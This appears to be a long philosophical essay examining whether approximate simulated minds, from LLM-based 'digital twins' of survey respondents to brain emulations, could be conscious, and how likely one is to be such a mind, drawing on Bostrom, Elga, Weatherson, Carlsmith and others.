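The copies were worse at predicting choices when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies given both the interview and the survey answers missed the real choice by 0.29 on average. Copies given only demographic facts missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice missed by 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure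 to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the models tend to pick whatever earns the most. They suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how people act on them when there are incentives. This gap matters for the LessWrong argument, which depends on how people respond to incentives.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less individual likeness. They used a public dataset on about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and willingness to share news articles. They measured accuracy by how close the copy's answer came to the person's. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy chose 6, the copy scored 0.833. Copies with the full set of answers averaged 0.748, copies with only demographic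 facts 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave unusually high answers had copies that did the same. The correlation between people's answers and those of their full copies averaged about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. This was higher than the 0.145 for the demographic copies but still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

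The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so their numbers don't contradict each other. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests and found that copies given only demographic facts agreed more with a generic model than with the person they were supposed to represent. Copies given interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%. Detailed records can evidently make a copy answer survey questions somewhat like the individual. Peng's results suggest that this likeness weakens when the subject is new, and deciding whether to help create a powerful mind would be a new subject for nearly everybody.

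Even the best of these results concern recorded answers to questionnaires and short tasks. **Identity from the Outside* (2026)*, a paper on AI copies of personalities, points out that they don't test whether a copy could pass for the person in conversation, with people who know them well, or over a long period. Nor has anybody shown that the copies are minds. One language model played all 1,052 of Park's participants in turn, with a different file in front of it each time and an instruction to imitate the person described. (Whether such a model could have experiences of its own is a separate question.)

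### Brain emulation

In the same team's longer **State of Brain Emulation Report 2025**, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this kind of imitation from emulation. Their terms are narrower than the ones used here. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

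Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but the diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation of the brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. Emulation comes closer to the same-choice standard, which requires the same reasons as well as the same choice.

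To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that combines them. They have come furthest with very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Modelling or recording so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours |
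| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, with error-checking under way | Recordings cover about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain | Models predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified models at human scale, as tests of feasibility |

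Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, not even the worm's. Researchers map wiring by slicing up a dead brain, and they can't yet work out from the wiring alone how the neurons behaved. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) therefore names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article from the Allen Institute, which took part in the State of Brain Emulation report, puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

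A powerful simulator might not face today's technical limits, but it would still need a brain to scan. If the possible creator lives in another universe, the simulator can only scan the brains available to it and learn from them how human brains vary. It could then generate new brains that vary in the same way, which would improve its sample of typical people. Some of these minds might work as human minds do, down to the synapses, without closely resembling any particular possible creator.

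## Whether approximate minds would be conscious

A simulated brain might work like a human one down to the synapses and still experience nothing, but the LessWrong argument depends on it having experiences. Someone tasting coffee knows that they are having an experience, so if programs never have experiences, that person isn't a program, however many simulations there are. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this point in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* about Bostrom, who assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious.

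A program without experiences could still produce the sentence "I taste coffee, so I am not a program", and the sentence would be false. This needn't worry someone who says the same thing while actually tasting coffee. The simulator could use such a program to predict choices, but a possible creator would have no personal stake in how the simulator treated the program, because nobody would experience the reward or punishment.

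Few people are certain whether programs can be conscious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that they can, and would be almost sure of being simulated if so. The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them, which gives about a 40% chance of being simulated, though some rules for counting observers give other answers.

### Substrate independence

Bostrom assumes a form of substrate independence, the idea that mental states can arise in many kinds of material as long as the system has the right computational structure. He needs only a weak version, that a computer would produce experiences if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example neuron by neuron. His argument doesn't require this to be a necessary truth, or require a program to be conscious just because it behaves like a human being in every situation. He calls this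 version widely accepted and leaves the arguments for it to others.

Even the weak version covers a brain the simulator made up, provided it works as human brains do. It doesn't cover a language model that imitates a survey respondent, because such a model reproduces the answers without reproducing anybody's neurons. If the simulator used such imitations to save computation, premise 3 would need a stronger assumption than Bostrom's.

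The best-known argument for substrate independence imagines surgeons who replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon devices. Each device gives the same outputs as the old neuron for the same inputs, so the man, Joe, behaves as he always did, even when no neurons are left. The philosopher David Chalmers considers two ways Joe could have lost his experiences during the process. If they vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took him from a normal mental life to none. If they faded, at some point Joe saw tepid pink but insisted that he saw bright red, although he was rational and paying attention. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original.

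The philosopher John Searle imagines that Joe does notice. Joe tries to cry out that he is going blind, but hears himself calmly report seeing a red object. But if the devices do everything the neurons did, Joe's panic has no effect on his brain, which is at least as strange as the outcomes Chalmers rejects.

Seth's longer article, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, collects objections to the thought experiment. Ned Block thinks the thought experiment begs the question. If the material matters, Joe's experiences do change, and he may not notice because a change in experience isn't always experienced as a change. Other critics doubt that anyone could build the devices. Some neurons apparently fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide,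 a chemical messenger that drifts freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

Chalmers's supporters could reply that a living neuron doesn't behave exactly the same way twice, so a device only has to stay within the normal range. This seems a fair answer to worries about tiny errors, but it doesn't settle which features of a neuron have to stay within that range. Most disagreement about digital consciousness is over that question.

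### Three objections to digital consciousness

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues that substrate independence is a matter of degree and there isn't much of it. Brains contain slow electrical rhythms that spread over large areas, as well as the brief spikes that neurons send to each other. The rhythms affect how likely a neuron is to fire, and its firing changes the rhythms. A slight difference in when a neuron fires may change which group of cells it acts with. A computer can store the rhythm's strength at many points as a list of numbers and keep updating the list. Godfrey-Smith thinks such a list represents the rhythm, but the computer needs a physical version of it. He says he would bet on this picture, but grants that he can't show that substrate independence is false.

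Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers for a different reason. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how far a system's physical causes and effects form a whole that can't be reduced to its parts. Two systems can behave identically and differ in Φ. In an example from *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a network in which signals only travel forward has zero Φ, even if it does exactly what a network with feedback loops does. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a digital computer would probably separate into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Under the theory, however, a silicon brain whose physical structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious, so consciousness doesn't require biology.

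According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers has asked why a conventional computer should count as unconscious on this theory. The theory considers every way of dividing up a system, so some part of the computer might have a Φ above zero. But that would help the simulator very little, because a small piece of circuitry with some experience of its own need not have the experiences of the person the program simulates.

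Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on life. On his account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and our experience is its best guess. It also predicts the state of the body to keep things like heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits, and our moods and emotions reflect how well this is going. Every cell also works to stay alive by continually rebuilding the material it is made of. Computers do nothing like this. A program would also be the same program if a million years passed between two of its steps, whereas a living body can't pause.

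Seth says he has no conclusive argument for this and that he holds a minority position. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth's account also seems to explain why human experience includes moods and bodily feelings better than it shows that a mind without a living body would have no experience.

A simulated calculation is a real calculation, whereas a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Critics of digital consciousness often cite the rainstorm, but their objection holds only if consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set out what would have to be true for consciousness to be like arithmetic. The machine's own physical states must go through changes corresponding to those in a brain,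 and would have to do so under other inputs and disturbances as well. It isn't enough for an observer to be able to read the computer's numbers as voltages in a brain. If consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any machine organised this way is conscious, whether or not people call it a simulation.

Kanai and Ma don't claim that today's computers meet this condition. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the structure it lacks. Godfrey-Smith, Seth and the defenders of integrated information theory all identify such a structure, so Kanai and Ma have answered the remark about rain but not these three objections.

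### Removing detail

Even if Bostrom is right that a neuron-by-neuron simulation would be conscious, the simulator could be tempted to use something cruder to run more minds. Going from Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation a brain requires to his lowest would let it run a thousand times as many, but this would cover only about ten more missing bits of information about a possible creator. The simulator would gain little, and the cruder minds might not be conscious.

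Nobody knows what would happen to a mind's experiences if a simulation left out some of its detail. They might fade, as they do when somebody falls asleep and awareness breaks into fragments that become shorter and less frequent. They might stop once a certain amount of detail was gone, or stay whole because the missing detail never mattered. The answer could also depend on the kind of detail. Leaving out individual molecules in a synapse might change nothing, while cutting the feedback between brain regions might end experience.

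If experiences fade in approximate minds, a person with vivid, continuous experiences is probably not one of the faint minds. Vividness and continuity are weaker evidence than they seem, since people overestimate how much of a scene they see sharply.

### How many minds a million copies make

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one, and argues that they have two. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no moral reason against it, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably already exists somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain. For the simulator, this question matters only when two approximate minds are exactly alike, because minds with different childhoods and thoughts have different experiences and count separately on either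 view.

Bostrom then considers cases between one mind and two. He imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious program into two by inserting insulation down the middle of every wire and component. If he splits the components one at a time, the first few splits add no experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have any. Once the separate circuitry is extensive enough, and stays separate for long enough, it produces a fragment of a second stream of experience. Each fragment is a complete copy of some part of the first stream.

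Bostrom considers a computer built from unreliable logic gates. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but each of his gates has only a 99% chance of giving the right output each time. Such a computer will normally go wrong, but suppose that by luck every gate gives the right output throughout a run. The computer would have run the conscious program if its gates had been perfectly reliable. If the gates had ignored their inputs and given random outputs, the same sequence would have been a coincidence, and Bostrom thinks there would be no mind. He finds it implausible that experience switches off at some exact level of reliability in between. Part of the experience can't be missing either, because every part depends on equally unreliable gates.

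He concludes that the quantity of experience can vary while its character stays the same. A lucky run might amount to 0.85 of a mind, and a million such runs to 850,000 minds. None of these minds would feel incomplete. There would be less pain in 0.85 of a mind than in a whole one, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two suffer equally.

Such runs would hardly ever happen. The chance that gates of this kind perform even a million operations without a mistake is

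$$0.99^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-4365}$$

and Bostrom's estimates for a brain start at a hundred trillion operations per second. For a lucky second to be at all likely, the gates would have to be so reliable that the fraction would be very close to one. (A design that tolerates errors, as brains do, could use less reliable parts, and it is less clear how to count the result.)

A crude simulation is also a different thing from an unreliable one, because a simplified model of a brain can run without a single error. So the figure of 850,000 doesn't carry over to a million crude copies, and their number depends on how missing detail affects experience:

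| Effect of the missing detail | What a million crude copies amount to |
|---|---|
| None | A million minds with experiences like ours |
| Fainter or more fragmented experiences | A million dim minds |
| No experiences below a threshold that the copies fail to reach | No minds |
| The same experiences in a smaller quantity | Somewhere between none and a million |

The last row also weakens Chalmers's argument about Joe. Bostrom points out that the quantity of Joe's experience could shrink as silicon replaces more of his brain, while red still looked just as red to him. Joe would then notice nothing, because the quality of his experience would not change. Bostrom adds that Chalmers's conclusion may be right for other reasons.

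### Living people in a staged environment

A defender of the LessWrong argument can avoid all these doubts about software by supposing that the approximate minds have living bodies. The simulator could grow people and raise them on a planet that it had arranged to look like a possible creator's home. Their brains would have ordinary rhythms and metabolism, so they would be conscious on every view described here, and someone who knew they were conscious could not conclude that they weren't one of these people. The simulator would also have less to invent, because real pond water, for example, already contains microbes. It would mainly have to fake the sky and the historical record.

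But this would take far more energy and matter. Godfrey-Smith argues that simulated minds need few resources only if they are pure software, since living ones need food. The planet-sized computer could run about $10^{25}$ minds at Bostrom's higher estimate. A living person uses about 100 watts, so the same number of people would need $10^{27}$ watts, more than twice the output of the Sun. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh as much as a hundred Earths. Living brains without bodies, fed with artificial signals, would still need about half the Sun's output and weigh more than two Earths. If the simulator used eight billion living people instead, they would cover only 33 missing bits about a possible creator, compared with at least 83 for the computer.

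Living people also take decades to grow up, unless the simulator can build adults with memories. The simulator can't run them faster than real time, or go back to a saved point and try again if one of them notices something odd.

Purpose-built hardware might be a compromise. Defenders of integrated information theory could accept that a silicon brain is conscious if it has the right physical connections, and Godfrey-Smith might accept this if it also has the right rhythms. But each mind would need its own brain, and Bostrom's figures for a general-purpose computer would no longer apply. The staged environment therefore makes premise 3 much more likely to be true, but the simulator can cover far fewer possible people, so a smaller share of all people would be approximate minds.

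### The moral status of approximate minds

If approximate minds are conscious, the simulator creates conscious beings to influence possible creators, and whatever it does to these beings in response to their choices serves the same purpose. Even if it treats them well, it deceives them about where they are and uses them as instruments.

Bostrom considers whether advanced civilizations might all decide that simulating their ancestors is wrong because of the suffering involved. He doubts it, since most people think it is very good that the human race exists, and it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral. He adds that even if the civilizations agreed, they would also have to be able to enforce a ban. His defence suits a simulation of ordinary human history better than a plan based on threats, in which the simulator would cause suffering on purpose. If the simulator only gave rewards,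 the approximate minds might be glad to exist, and the objection would mainly be to deceiving them.

Godfrey-Smith thinks running a world like ours for recreation would be rather sadistic. Seth believes creating conscious machines would be an "ethical disaster", because they might suffer, possibly in exponentially growing numbers. He thinks nobody should deliberately try, although he doubts ordinary computers could be conscious.

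If Bostrom is right about identical brains, each extra copy of a suffering mind adds suffering, and the simulator couldn't excuse itself on the grounds that the same experience already exists elsewhere. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists as open questions whether consciousness comes in degrees and, if so, whether equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are. A mind without experiences might also have moral claims. According to a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, the moral status of a sophisticated, self-conscious computer mind that has no experiences is hard to judge, because accounts of moral status usually start from healthy adults, who have both self-consciousness and experiences.

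A considerate simulator might use only programs without experiences and rely on possible creators to assume that the programs were conscious. But a possible creator who expected the simulator to use only such programs would have no reason to think they might be one of them.

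## Whether you could be an imperfect simulation of someone else

The questioner on LessWrong worried about being a poor likeness of somebody else and having no way to find out. Such a mind would indeed have no way to find out. Suppose an approximate mind remembers a yellow kitchen from her childhood, and a possible creator who is otherwise very like her grew up with a blue one. Her sister will also remember a yellow kitchen, and old photographs will show one, because they belong to the same simulation. She could discover the difference only by comparing herself with the possible creator, and she has no access to that person.

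An unsimulated woman who grew up with a yellow kitchen would make the same checks and get the same results. If simulated and unsimulated people are equally certain to find nothing wrong, then finding nothing wrong doesn't change the odds. Someone who put the chance of being an imperfect simulation at one in a million before checking should keep that estimate afterwards. So the questioner's point makes the possibility hard to rule out but no more likely.

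### Being simulated and being inaccurate

You could be simulated without being inaccurate, since a simulator could scan a brain and run a perfect copy of it. A mind can be inaccurate only if there is someone it is supposed to match. A police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description can get the nose wrong. But if the artist invents a face that happens to resemble a real person except for the nose, the nose isn't a mistake, because the drawing wasn't meant to show that person.

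The simulator in the LessWrong argument, like the artist with the sketchbook, has no particular person in mind. An approximate mind might resemble thousands of possible creators, each in different respects, or it might resemble nobody. So you usually wouldn't be an imperfect simulation of any one person. If you had experiences, you would be a person in your own right, and your differences from any possible creator would matter mainly to the simulator, which needs you and that creator to make the same choice.

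The accuracy of the simulations indirectly affects how likely you are to be simulated at all. The less closely the approximate minds resemble ordinary people, the fewer of them will have evidence like yours.

### The bland indifference principle

Bostrom's bland indifference principle turns a share of people into a degree of belief. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, writes it as

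$$Cr(SIM \mid f_{sim} = x) = x$$

Here $Cr$ is a person's credence, $SIM$ is the claim "I am simulated", and the vertical bar means "on the assumption that". The principle doesn't specify what share of people with experiences like yours are simulated, but if you learned that it was 20%, you should be 20% confident that you were. If you thought the share was equally likely to be zero or 90%, you should be 45% confident.

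Bostrom defends the principle by considering what would happen if everybody guessed whether they live early in history, before anybody has run a simulation. If simulated people will eventually far outnumber unsimulated ones, almost everybody would be correct if they all guessed that they don't.

This depends on who counts as "everybody". In his 2003 paper, Bostrom counts all people with human-type experiences, even if those experiences differ, as long as you have no information that bears on which minds are simulated. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, finds the principle unclear and distinguishes five ways to read it. He argues that it is false on two readings, fails to support Bostrom's conclusion on another two, and on the fifth needs an extra assumption that we have no reason to believe. A principle of this kind is easier to assess when everyone involved has exactly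 the same experiences.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, whose messages he knows are always true, tells him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. The force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

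The force can't reach Dr. Evil and threatens only Dup. But Dr. Evil can't tell from his experience which of the two he is. Elga concludes that he should be exactly as confident of being Dup as of being Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. A threat against a copy therefore gives the original a reason to comply, even though the original is safe. Dr. Evil has this reason because he might be Dup, in which case surrendering would save him. He doesn't have to care about Dup or believe that his own choice influences Dup's.

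Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil don't show that he isn't Dup, because Dup has the same memories and his are misleading. Elga compares Dr. Evil's situation to that of O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one o'clock, he remembers no earlier waking, but this gives him no reason to favour one o'clock over two, because he wouldn't remember an earlier waking at two either.

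The principle behind both cases is that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world (a complete way things could be) and nobody could tell them apart from the inside. Elga rejects a stronger principle that drops the same-world condition. It would require you to be as confident that you are a deluded brain in a vat as that the world is the ordinary one, which he calls absurd. Being unsure which of two existing people you are is different from doubting whether the world is anything like what you believe.

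To show that the credences should be exactly equal, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. A man called Al goes to sleep. Experimenters toss the coin and then duplicate him, whichever way it lands. In the morning Al and his duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10%.
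- If he learned that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, it should still be 10%.

These claims fix all four possibilities:

| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% | 50% |

For heads to keep a 10% chance after either piece of news, "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" must each be nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely. Together they make up 90%, so each is 45%. "Heads and Al" is then 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate".

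Only the last of the three claims is controversial. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only one person wakes up and the other stays in a coma. Al wakes if the coin landed heads, and the duplicate wakes if it landed tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody with these memories was going to wake up either way. If Al trusted his memory of being Al, he would announce with relief that Al was the one who woke, but the duplicate would announce the same thing.

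Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this reasoning is circular, since it works only for someone who already accepts the equal split. A short calculation shows how that could be. Let $a$ be the credence Al would have in being Al if both men woke up. When he learns that only one of them has woken, his credence in heads becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a + 0.9\,(1-a)}$$

This equals 10% only if $a$ is one half. If he trusts his memories enough to start with $a$ at 90%, the result is 50%, and Elga's argument gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

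Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), doubts that Dr. Evil should have a definite credence about who he is. A roulette player faces what Weatherson calls risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same chance, while someone who wonders what copper will cost in twenty years faces uncertainty, because she has no basis for exact probabilities. Weatherson thinks that ignorance about who one is is a case of uncertainty. Dr. Evil could treat both possibilities alike without settling on 50%, for instance by giving each a range from 20% to 80%.

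He also thinks that Al, on waking, may no longer have grounds for giving the coin definite odds. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this, so she thinks there is a one in six chance that the die landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating next door because he has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if the second horse won. She knows nothing about the horses, so she no longer has good grounds for one in six. Similarly, the man who wakes alone learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

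These objections show that Elga needs more support for a probability of exactly one half, but even a 20% chance of being Dup would leave Dr. Evil at serious risk of torture. Weatherson also allows a range from zero to 100%, which would give Dr. Evil no guidance. To feel safe, he would need some reason to think that he isn't Dup, and his memories can't provide one. Some philosophers would say that he does have a reason. On Timothy Williamson's view, for example, what you know is part of your evidence, so a person who knows that he has hands has evidence that a handless brain in a vat lacks, even if everything seems the same to both. Elga's principle assumes instead that evidence depends on how things seem from the inside.

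The number of duplicates also matters. Elga recalls a story of Hartry Field's about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them experiences is about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If he is confident that some of the brains have experiences just like his, he can reasonably wonder whether he is one of them. If very many of them do, he should be confident that he is. Dr. Evil could defend himself by installing hundreds of brains in his own battlestation, all with experiences that match his, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands, and he could then build millions. Elga admits that he is uncomfortable letting the fate of the Earth depend on this "brain race".

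### People with different bookshelves

Elga's principle doesn't cover approximate minds, because their names, childhoods and surroundings differ from those of any possible creator. Weatherson shows that it can't simply be extended to minds that are nearly alike. In his example, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and puts the thousand women in a ring of coloured cells. The colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so that each cell looks exactly like the next. If any two neighbouring cells deserve equal credence, then all the cells do, and a woman looking at a green wall should think she is just as likely to be in the red cell as in a green one. Weatherson suggests fixing this by treating two predicaments as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other predicaments, but this makes the principle narrower.

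Dr. Evil also has a reason to trust his memories that an approximate mind would lack. Elga assumes Dr. Evil knows that people can be duplicated but not that memories can be made from nothing, so Dr. Evil can conclude that someone had the experiences he remembers. Similarly, a person with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear can conclude that someone once held it. The LessWrong simulator may have to invent memories, so an approximate mind could remember holding the bear even if nobody ever did.

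The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument, only one of which needs exact duplicates. That type starts with a map of the world as we ordinarily understand it. The map shows you, your room and your town, and, in the distant future, many simulations run by your descendants. If a billion of the simulated people had exactly your experiences, you couldn't tell which person on the map was you. But your descendants won't know which books are on your shelf, so none of the people they simulate will have the same ones. You can therefore look at your shelf and tell that you are the unsimulated person on the map.

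Carlsmith thinks this version of the argument fails, but he doesn't find the bookshelf reassuring. Imagine a scientist about to press a button that will create nine simulated copies of her. The copies will share all her experiences except for some random specks of light in her visual field. It would be silly for her to point to one of the specks as proof that she was the original. But if the button would create nine squid people with tentacles, it seems sensible for her to infer from her human arms that she isn't one of them. Carlsmith argues that the two inferences have the same structure, so we should treat them alike.

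The other type of argument compares several maps. Suppose that before you knew anything about yourself, you learned that the world contained one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine realistic simulated ones. You also learned that somewhere in it was a man named Joe with a particular set of books. You would have no reason to expect the books in the unsimulated century rather than in any one of the simulations. This gives ten equally likely maps, each with the books in a different place. If you then learn that you are Joe, looking at the books rules out none of the maps, so you should be 10% confident that you are unsimulated.

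The argument requires that your exact experiences were about as likely to occur inside a simulation as outside one. Approximate minds could meet that condition even if no simulation repeats those experiences.

### The odds of being an approximate mind

Suppose that a simulator runs $N$ approximate minds, each with a chance $s$ of having exactly your evidence, meaning everything you seem to perceive and remember. Suppose also that one unsimulated person has exactly this evidence. On average, $N \times s$ approximate minds will share it, so the odds that you are simulated are $Ns$ to 1, and the probability is

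$$\frac{Ns}{Ns+1}$$

For a trillion approximate minds ($N = 10^{12}$), the result depends almost entirely on $s$:

| Chance that one approximate mind has your exact evidence | Expected number that have it | Probability that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-15}$ | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1 | 50% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1,000 | about 99.9% |

The counting rule here weights people by how many of them you expect to have your evidence, so a world where more people have it counts for more. A different rule would leave your credence in each possible world unchanged and divide it equally among the people in that world who have your evidence. In the top row, the chance that some approximate mind shares your evidence is about one in a thousand. If one does, you are equally likely under this rule to be that mind or the unsimulated person, so the probability is 0.05% instead of 0.1%. The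 probability in the middle row falls to 37%, and in the bottom row it stays at about 99.9%. The choice of rule never changes the probability by more than a factor of two, while a millionfold change in $s$ takes it from negligible to nearly 100%.

A realistic $s$ would probably be far smaller than any in the table. If your evidence consisted of only 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to go either way, $s$ would be about $8\times10^{-31}$. Even with the $10^{25}$ minds that Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run, your chance of being simulated would then be less than one in 100,000. You have far more than 100 facts as evidence, so this calculation seems to remove the worry entirely.

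But the calculation takes for granted that some unsimulated person has exactly your evidence. You can be sure of this if you are that person. If you are simulated, perhaps nobody outside the simulation has your books or remembers your childhood. A fairer comparison treats both sides as matters of chance. If there are $M$ unsimulated people, each with a chance $u$ of having exactly your evidence, the odds become

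$$Ns : Mu$$

When $s$ and $u$ are equal, they cancel, and the odds that you are simulated are the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, as in Bostrom's argument. Your bookshelf is extremely unlikely to occur in any particular simulation, but if it is equally unlikely in any particular unsimulated home, seeing it is no evidence about whether you are simulated.

Coarser evidence works in a similar way. Suppose you describe yourself only as an adult human who is thinking about simulations. Perhaps one in a thousand of the trillion approximate minds fits this description, or a billion minds, along with a million unsimulated people. The odds that you are simulated are then 1,000 to 1, although the top row of the table gave 0.1% for the same trillion minds. Now suppose that anyone who fits the description, simulated or not, has one chance in a trillion of also having the rest of your evidence.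 The expected numbers of people with your exact evidence are then 0.001 simulated and 0.000001 unsimulated, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1. The table's figure is much lower because it is based on one guaranteed unsimulated person with your exact evidence, rather than an expected 0.000001.

A coarse description is misleading when it omits something that differs between the two groups. If all the approximate minds live on a planet with two moons and you see only one, the odds of 1,000 to 1 no longer apply, because you can't be one of them. You might still be in some other simulation. A less obvious difference would have a smaller effect. If experiences like yours were a thousand times rarer among approximate minds than among unsimulated people, the odds would fall by a factor of a thousand.

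For the LessWrong argument, then, a great deal depends on the ratio of $s$ to $u$. If the simulator knows what possible creators are usually like, the ratio could be close to one. If it has only its own world to go by, approximate minds might resemble its neighbours and hardly ever have experiences like ours. Nobody has any evidence about which is the case. (In an infinite world the totals may be infinite too, and Bostrom suggests comparing densities instead.)

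### How much large numbers can prove

Carlsmith is wary of the second type of argument even though he prefers it. One difficulty is that what seems equally likely depends on how you describe the alternatives. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between zero and one foot long. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube has sides shorter than half a foot is one half. But such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is one quarter. If all volumes are equally likely, it is one eighth. Deciding that a human life is as likely to occur in a simulation as outside one could involve a similarly arbitrary choice of description.

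Another difficulty is that a large enough number of simulations can outweigh almost any reason to doubt that you are in one. Suppose you think each simulation is ten times less likely to contain your experiences than the unsimulated world is. If there are a thousand simulations, the odds that you are in one are still 100 to 1. Anybody can imagine a world with a million times as many simulations, or a million times as many demons who deceive people. Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning an epistemic Pascal's mugging, because it uses an enormous number where it should use evidence.

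One can resist the argument by giving less credence to worlds with enormous numbers of observers, which is consistent with the comparison of maps. Joe's ten maps all contained the same number of people, so there was no reason to favour any of them. But a world with a trillion trillion approximate minds is very different from a world with none, and one can reasonably think it much less likely. Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists because a source that never lies told him so, but possible creators have received no such message. They therefore have to multiply the odds by their credence that the simulator exists.

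The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2021 that we are almost certainly simulated even if we doubt that humanity will ever run many simulations. Suppose you begin by assuming that you are unsimulated, and give a 1% chance to humanity's one day running a million simulated histories and a 99% chance to its running none. You then accept that, if the simulated histories exist, you are a million times more likely to be in one of them than in the real history that came first. On Carlsmith's reading, Thomas keeps the original ratio of 1 to 99 between the two ways of being unsimulated. The three possibilities then have these relative weights:

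| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| You are unsimulated, and humanity will run a million simulated histories | 1 |
| You are in one of the simulated histories | 1,000,000 |
| You are unsimulated, and humanity will run none | 99 |

This makes it 99.99% likely that you are simulated. Carlsmith replies that you don't have to keep the ratio. You could leave the last possibility at 99% and move nearly all of the remaining 1% to being simulated. This would also make being simulated a million times more likely than being in the real history before the simulations. The count determines how to divide your credence within a world full of simulations, but not how likely such a world is.

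### Trusting your own reasoning

Birch objects that the simulation argument relies on selective scepticism. People who accept it rely on what they have learned about brains and computers to conclude that they may be wrong about where they live. But they learned about brains and computers in the same way they learned where they live, by observing the world around them. If that world is a simulation, their physics textbooks may describe only the simulation.

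Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the reality outside it must allow simulations and contain at least one, so the third of his three propositions is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is what it seems to be, so the original argument applies and at least one of the three is probably true.

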